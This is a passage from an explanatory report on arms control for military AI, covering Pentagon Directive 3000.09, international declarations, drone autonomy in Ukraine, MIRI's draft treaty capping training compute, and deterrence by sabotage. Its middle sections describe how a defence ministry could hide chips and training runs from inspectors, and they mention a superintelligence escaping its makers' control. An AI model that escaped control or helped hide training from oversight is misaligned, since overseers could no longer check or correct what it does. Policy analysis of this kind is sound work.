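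Detecting a violation is harder too. Large numbers of soldiers with burned retinas would be strong evidence that someone had used a blinding laser. But a tank destroyed by an autonomous drone looks the same as one destroyed by a piloted drone, and the difference between the drones may be a setting that an engineer can change overnight. Investigators might recover the software from a wreck, but it might not show whether a person had approved the attack.

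In both cases, the largest military powers resisted for a long time. The United States opposed the laser ban for years and then reversed its position within a few months, so its refusal in November 2026 does not prove that it will refuse in 2028. But the Pentagon was giving up a minor programme in 1995, whereas limits on autonomous weapons would restrict one of its largest.

### The Pentagon's rules for itself

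The United States has restrained its own autonomous weapons to some extent without a treaty, through Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Paul Scharre led the drafting of the first version in 2012, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023.

Officials first decide whether the drone can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It can, so it needs a special review before formal development begins. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. They check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The drone must also be able to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and, if it can't, stop or ask for instructions. It also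 needs a testing plan, safeguards against tampering, and a preliminary legal review.

The contractor then builds and tests the drone. Testers have to try it in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, and look for failures such as attacks on the wrong target. The drone then needs a second review before the Air Force can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The officials now need results instead of plans. They also check that operators have training and a display they can understand, and that the lawyers have finished their work. If engineers later change the drone enough that it works differently, it may need to go through the process again.

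The directive bans no type of weapon. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, though people often say it does, and "appropriate" judgement may mean no more than a commander's decision to launch. Defensive systems that protect bases, ships and vehicles under human supervision need no senior review, and neither do semi-autonomous weapons, such as the drone whose pilot marks the tank. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines or other agencies such as the CIA. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for an urgent military need, but not the legal review. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's own policy.

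It is hard to know whether the directive has stopped anything, because the Pentagon does not publish which systems its officials have approved or refused, and a contractor who expects a refusal may never apply. The rules do at least force someone to test a weapon and sign the decision, which should prevent some accidents. They also show that a military will accept limits that make its weapons more reliable, since commanders don't want a drone that attacks their own troops.

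The 2023 version was still the Pentagon's policy when OpenAI signed its agreement at the end of February 2026, and OpenAI's published terms cite it by date. A Secretary of Defense can change or cancel it with a signature. Congress requires the secretary to report any change within 30 days, but this only gives members a chance to object, not the power to block the change. Senator Slotkin's bill, introduced in March 2026, would put limits on autonomous killing into law so that a secretary could not remove them.

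### Declarations and the nuclear statement

Governments have also made voluntary promises about military AI. In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of international summits on its responsible use. At the first, in The Hague, the United States proposed a separate political declaration, in which states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

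| Commitment | Date | Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action | February 2023 | About 60 states | Joined | Joined |
| American political declaration | Final text November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | Wrote it | Did not join |
| Seoul blueprint for action | September 2024 | 61 states | Joined | Did not join |
| Statement on nuclear use | November 2024 | Two states | Joined | Joined |
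| A Coruña summit declaration | February 2026 | 35 of 85 countries present | Did not join | Did not join |

Support for the texts produced by the summits on military AI has fallen, even though they are not binding. Russia has endorsed none of them, and at the third summit, in Spain, neither the United States nor China endorsed the text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem there as a prisoner's dilemma.

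At a meeting in Peru, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022. The early draft of the American political declaration also included one, but the final text left it out.

Biden and Xi agreed on one sentence, with no definition of human control and no way to check compliance. An officer with four minutes to act on an AI system's warning of an attack is formally in control, and the statement does not cover such warnings. Still, it is the only one of these commitments that the United States and China made directly to each other. It probably succeeded for much the same reasons as the laser ban, because it covered one narrow use and neither leader wanted to hand the decision to AI anyway. In December 2025 the General Assembly went further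 and demanded human control over nuclear command and communication systems that include AI, but its resolutions do not bind the nuclear powers.

### What the wars have done to the talks

Autonomous weapons were mostly hypothetical when the talks began. In 2021 a UN panel reported that a Turkish-made drone called the Kargu-2 might have hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without a link to its operator, though the panel did not establish that the drone had chosen its own targets. In the full-scale war in Ukraine, which began in 2022, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many piloted drones never reach their targets, and both have responded with software that can finish an attack without the pilot.

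Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of these ranges (15% and 75%), an army would need an average of about 6.7 drones per hit without the software and 1.3 with it. Most of these systems still attack a target that a person has picked, but an army that has seen a fivefold improvement from automating the last part of the flight will want to know whether automating the rest would improve results further.

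The fighting has made supporters of a treaty more determined. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes that the growing use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine, the Middle East and African civil wars prompted the latest calls for one. But the war in Ukraine has also made some of the countries in or near it less willing to vote for limits. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine accounted for six of the fifteen abstentions in 2024. Abstentions halved the next year, so that effect may have been temporary. Russia, which is fighting the war and has a veto in Geneva, seems unlikely to give up a weapon it is using.

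Activists told the Associated Press in November that drones that choose and strike targets on their own had been used in a few places but were not yet widespread. If that is right, there is still some time to agree on limits before armies depend on these weapons, as there was with blinding lasers. The expert group's mandate runs to the end of 2028, while the armies in Ukraine change their drones' software every few weeks.

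## Proposed agreements to halt superintelligence, and whether they could bind militaries

If the Geneva talks produce a treaty, it will limit machines that choose their own targets but will not stop an army from training a more capable general model. The main AI laws will not stop this either, because legislators deliberately excluded defence.

### Defence is exempt from AI law

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI according to how risky its use is. Article 2 excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" and applies "regardless of the type of entity", so the exclusion covers private contractors as well as ministries. Recital 24 justifies this on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is better suited to regulating defence. Under the same recital, a company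 that sells a chatbot to the public has to follow the act, but the act does not apply when an army uses that chatbot to plan an operation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act in July 2026 to simplify it but left the military exclusion unchanged.

Even without that exclusion, the act would do little about a dangerous military project. It does not cover research, testing or development before a system goes on sale or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that an advanced AI could already cause a catastrophe at that stage.

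The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. A member "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities that protect its national security. SecurityWeek, which quotes this text, remarks that almost anything can count as national security when tensions are high. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption". The European Commission (2025) notes that national security work must still respect human rights law, but that the treaty does not cover national defence at all, because the organisation's founding statute excludes it. The EU had left defence to international law, so the treaty does not provide the rules that EU law lacks.

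### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued for years that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025 four of its researchers published a draft treaty with a commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a shorter version under the same title at a conference in 2026. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, perhaps for decades.

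The draft has no military exemption. Each member promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so, which includes its own army. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is more explicit, since its second article prohibits the "civilian or military development" of dangerous AI.

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft limits the computing used in training. It treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This is one answer to Goertzel and Pitt's objection that general AI has no clear boundary.

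The agreement limits training by the number of floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Anyone may train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must submit its code and data beforehand, and an American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing at the site. Training above 10²⁴ is forbidden. Models that exist when the agreement takes effect may be trained further with up to 10²³ operations. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by 2025 about 30 models had passed 10²⁵. Companies could keep running existing models but could not train successors on the same scale.

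A limit on computing gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years, so 16 chips could do what about 1,300 did at the start. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. It suggests checking compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. This part of the agreement would be the hardest to verify because, as McGinnis argued in 2010, people can think of an algorithm anywhere.

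Chips are easier to track. Within 120 days, the draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would monitor the facilities with cameras and power meters, and could rerun a sample of the declared work to check the results. They could also slow the connections between chips to hinder training, which needs far more bandwidth than running a model. New chips would be tracked from the factory. This is feasible while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for printing them, although China is developing its own supply chain.

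Armed forces would find two of these rules especially hard to accept. A defence ministry that wanted to use more than 10²² operations to tune a model on classified data would have to give the agreement's technical staff supervised access to the data and get the signature of an inspector from its main rival. The draft includes safeguards against copying and lets the technical body exempt activities it considers safe, giving medical technology and self-driving vehicles as examples.

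The other rule concerns data centres that armies and intelligence agencies already run for purposes unrelated to training. The draft allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and admit foreign inspectors less freely, though the commentary acknowledges that other members may think this unfair. If the technical body still cannot tell what the chips are doing, their owner must switch them off. An intelligence agency would have to choose between showing a rival more than it wants to and losing the use of its computers.

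### A secret defence project under the agreement

Suppose that the United States and China have both signed, and that the defence ministry of one of them decides to train a forbidden model on a military base. How likely the other is to notice depends mostly on the size of the project. The draft's figures assume that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so N chips need this many seconds for a training run of C operations:

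C / (N × 10¹⁵)

The table applies this to the 10²⁴ limit and to a full year of training. The last column gives the draft's estimates of how hard it would be to find a group of chips that size.

| H100s or equivalent | Power for the chips alone | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Operations in a year | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | 3 × 10²⁷ | Easy to find |
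| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | 3 × 10²⁶ | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | 3 × 10²⁵ | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | 3 × 10²⁴ | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | 5 × 10²³ | No need to declare them |

A defence ministry trying to evade the agreement would first need chips. Inspectors would have several years of sales records, and according to the draft, even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels. But smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025. A ministry could also leave some chips off the register before inspections began.

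It then needs somewhere to put the chips. A site with 100,000 chips needs large power lines and gives off heat that satellites can detect. The draft suggests visiting aluminium smelters, which use comparable amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has turned one into a data centre. A thousand chips would be much easier to hide, because their 700 kilowatts could pass for a big base's ordinary electricity use.

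The project also needs people. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. If several dozen of those few hundred left their jobs for no obvious reason, a foreign intelligence agency might well notice. Members of the agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The commentary concedes that states may be unable to gather intelligence on "efforts conducted inside military facilities", so it relies heavily on whistleblowers. That is a lot to ask of them, given that Biopreparat was far bigger than this project would be and Western governments still learned its full scale only when senior people defected.

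If the rival becomes suspicious, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to an undeclared site. The accused country must let the inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then the rival may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. But the agreement's Executive Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, and its only members at first are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could block an investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Article III of another version of MIRI's treaty, the *If Anyone Builds It* version, creates a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. That would make it easier to catch a great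 power breaking the treaty, but would probably also make it harder to get one to sign.

A project with 100,000 chips would almost certainly be caught, and one with 10,000 probably would be. One with 1,000 would be harder to catch, and in a year it could perform about 30 times as many operations as the legal limit allows, more than the 10²⁵ that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. That would be far too few to produce superintelligence with the methods of 2025, but it might be enough after several years of secret improvements to the algorithms. The ban on research therefore has to stop projects that chip tracking misses.

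The ministry might also stop training new models for a while and use declared chips to run existing ones that do the research. Monitors can tell training from ordinary use fairly well, but would find it much harder to tell which questions a model is working on. The draft played this down because, as of August 2025, existing models did not seem able to advance the research much. Models now do a growing share of the research at the companies that make them, so this gap has widened since MIRI published the draft.

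### When a state breaks out openly

A government could also withdraw from the agreement. The draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the state must give up its large groups of chips or let inspectors destroy them. A state leaving to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to cooperate. It could expel the inspectors and start training the same day. With 10,000 chips, it would pass the legal limit in just over a day, although a serious attempt at superintelligence would presumably take much longer.

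Everyone would at least know about a project that broke the agreement. Other members could impose sanctions and, if those failed or there was no time for them, sabotage the project over the internet, seize chips or bomb the data centre. Members would agree in advance not to treat a limited attack of this kind as aggression. The commentary cites as precedents Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

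All of these precedents involve a country without nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, and a promise in Article XII is unlikely to restrain either country after an attack on its territory. The commentary mentions alternatives such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or keeping the most important data centres in third countries. Either would make breaking out of the agreement slower and more expensive, but a military would be reluctant to depend on computers that its rival could turn off.

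Scher and colleagues list secret state projects among the main threats to the agreement. They say leaders might have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a strategy that relies on threats instead of a treaty. It rejects a voluntary moratorium because the dangerous capabilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, are the ones that militaries want. It argues that a treaty without verification would be "toothless" and that states would break it without the threat of force. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, when they wrote the paper.

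Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence as an alternative. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A government that saw a rival close to superintelligence would face two dangers. The rival might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to do what it liked to other countries. The government therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the project first. The rival knows this and, if the threat is credible, does not try to build superintelligence.

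A state would escalate gradually, first spying, then secretly corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. It could next openly attack cooling systems and power plants with computer viruses, and consider missiles only after that. Burying a data centre would be a poor defence because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still sabotage it.

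If the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues worked, it would restrain a military without its consent, which no treaty can do. But it would restrain very little of what militaries do, because it would rule out only a bid for lasting dominance. They want the United States to adopt AI-enabled weapons and build more drones, and they would leave ordinary AI services alone.

Observing a rival's progress is a bigger problem than it was with nuclear weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, a country could wait until it was attacked and then retaliate, but under MAIM it has to strike before the rival finishes, so it must know how far the rival has got. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that states could not observe each other's AI projects well enough for this kind of deterrence to be reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that a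 single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to get into most of them. That may be true of companies, but researchers on a classified military project would presumably not use Slack.

Suppose a government has a 90% chance of detecting a rival's project and sabotage works 80% of the time. The project then has a 72% chance of being stopped (0.9 × 0.8) and a 28% chance of surviving. Leaders who expected superintelligence to give them permanent dominance might accept those odds, which are better than any country ever had of winning a nuclear war unharmed.

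Secrecy also makes it harder to deter a rival through sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail on their own, which makes sabotage easy to hide. But they also say that deterrence requires each side to know that the other is ready to attack. A government that thinks its training run failed because of a bug has not been deterred and will try again.

The other main objection is that threats can lead to war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also expect a rival to consider attacking a superintelligence project, but they see this as a reason not to start one. The attacker might believe it could keep the fighting limited by using cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, but the outcome would depend on how the victim responded. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to reduce the danger by having states agree on the order in which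 they would escalate and build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that states don't bomb data centres that are only running chatbots. Their strategy would then need much of the same verification as MIRI's treaty, which also depends on the threat of force.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Advocates of racing argue that the United States must get superintelligence first because it would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who had it would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". Dario Amodei of Anthropic called that year for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Aschenbrenner also argued that a comfortable lead would be safer, because the leader could slow down at the most dangerous moment without losing its lead. He considered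 a treaty unstable because, as Shulman and Armstrong had also warned, a party that cheated in secret could soon be too far ahead to catch.

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence could give a country an overwhelming military advantage, and argue that this makes racing to build it a bad idea. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, nuclear powers would go to great lengths to stop a rival from building it. An AI strong enough to overcome every other military would also be a disaster for its own country if it got out of control, which is more likely when development is rushed. Even if the Americans kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as over China, and could stage a coup.

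They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt described earlier. They illustrate this with values of 10 for a joint halt, 2 for winning, 1 for a race and 0 for halting alone. (Their printed table needs the second number in each cell to belong to the player choosing the row. Read in the usual order, it would make halting the best choice whatever the rival did.) With these values, the earlier formula gives

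p > (1 − 0) / ((1 − 0) + (10 − 2)) = 1/9

so a state should halt if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will. Inspections could be far from perfect and still provide that much confidence.

This result depends on the payoff of 2 for winning, which Katzke and Futerman chose to illustrate a world in which winning is nearly as bad as losing. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view would value winning at more than 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. Game theory cannot determine which value is right.

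In another of their examples, American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. They also think that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider equally bad. They will build, since 10% is less than 20%. They would hold back if inspections convinced them that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5%, or if they counted the risk of war and put the total risk of building at 25%. Inspectors can help lower the estimate of China's chances, but the estimate of the total risk of building depends on what officials believe about the technology.

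Katzke and Futerman also explain why inspections may be easier to accept for superintelligence than for military AI in general. They draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman argued that this problem is worst when a technology's military and civilian forms look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI as a whole meets both conditions. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be different because it would need enormous data centres of its own and nobody would depend on the system before it existed. A state could reduce the risk to its secrets by keeping its military AI in other buildings.

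This argument was more convincing in 2024. The companies closest to superintelligence now sell their models to the Pentagon, and each new model is both a commercial product and a step towards the next. An inspector could recognise a secret compound as a superintelligence project, but might find it harder to recognise one in the next version of a chatbot that the armed forces already use.

### Smaller steps, and what governments have done

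Some specialists expect little from traditional arms control, so they would start with more modest measures. In 2020, Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney recommended confidence-building measures for military AI, such as exchanging information, warning other governments of tests and agreeing on codes of conduct. These measures lower the risk of accidental war without limiting what anyone builds. Governments can agree to them more easily because they give up less, but without such limits the measures would not stop a superintelligence project.

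MIRI's own route to a treaty begins similarly. Its *Summary* (2026) describes the United States and China first promising not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and starting to track their own chips. They would then set up secure communication lines, warn each other before large training runs and test inspection methods together, and would agree to binding limits only after that.

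Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. In 2026 the administration still preferred agreements with AI companies to limits on them. China has been more open to international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to coordinate rules and help poorer countries use AI. The proposal did not limit the training of frontier models, and in February 2026 China did not endorse even the non-binding declaration on military AI at A Coruña.

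MIRI responds to the lack of political will by arguing that governments often refuse a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes them want it. If that happens, its draft agreement would save negotiators some time. They would still have to persuade two militaries to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, and research on how to inspect chips without exposing what else is on them is at an early stage.
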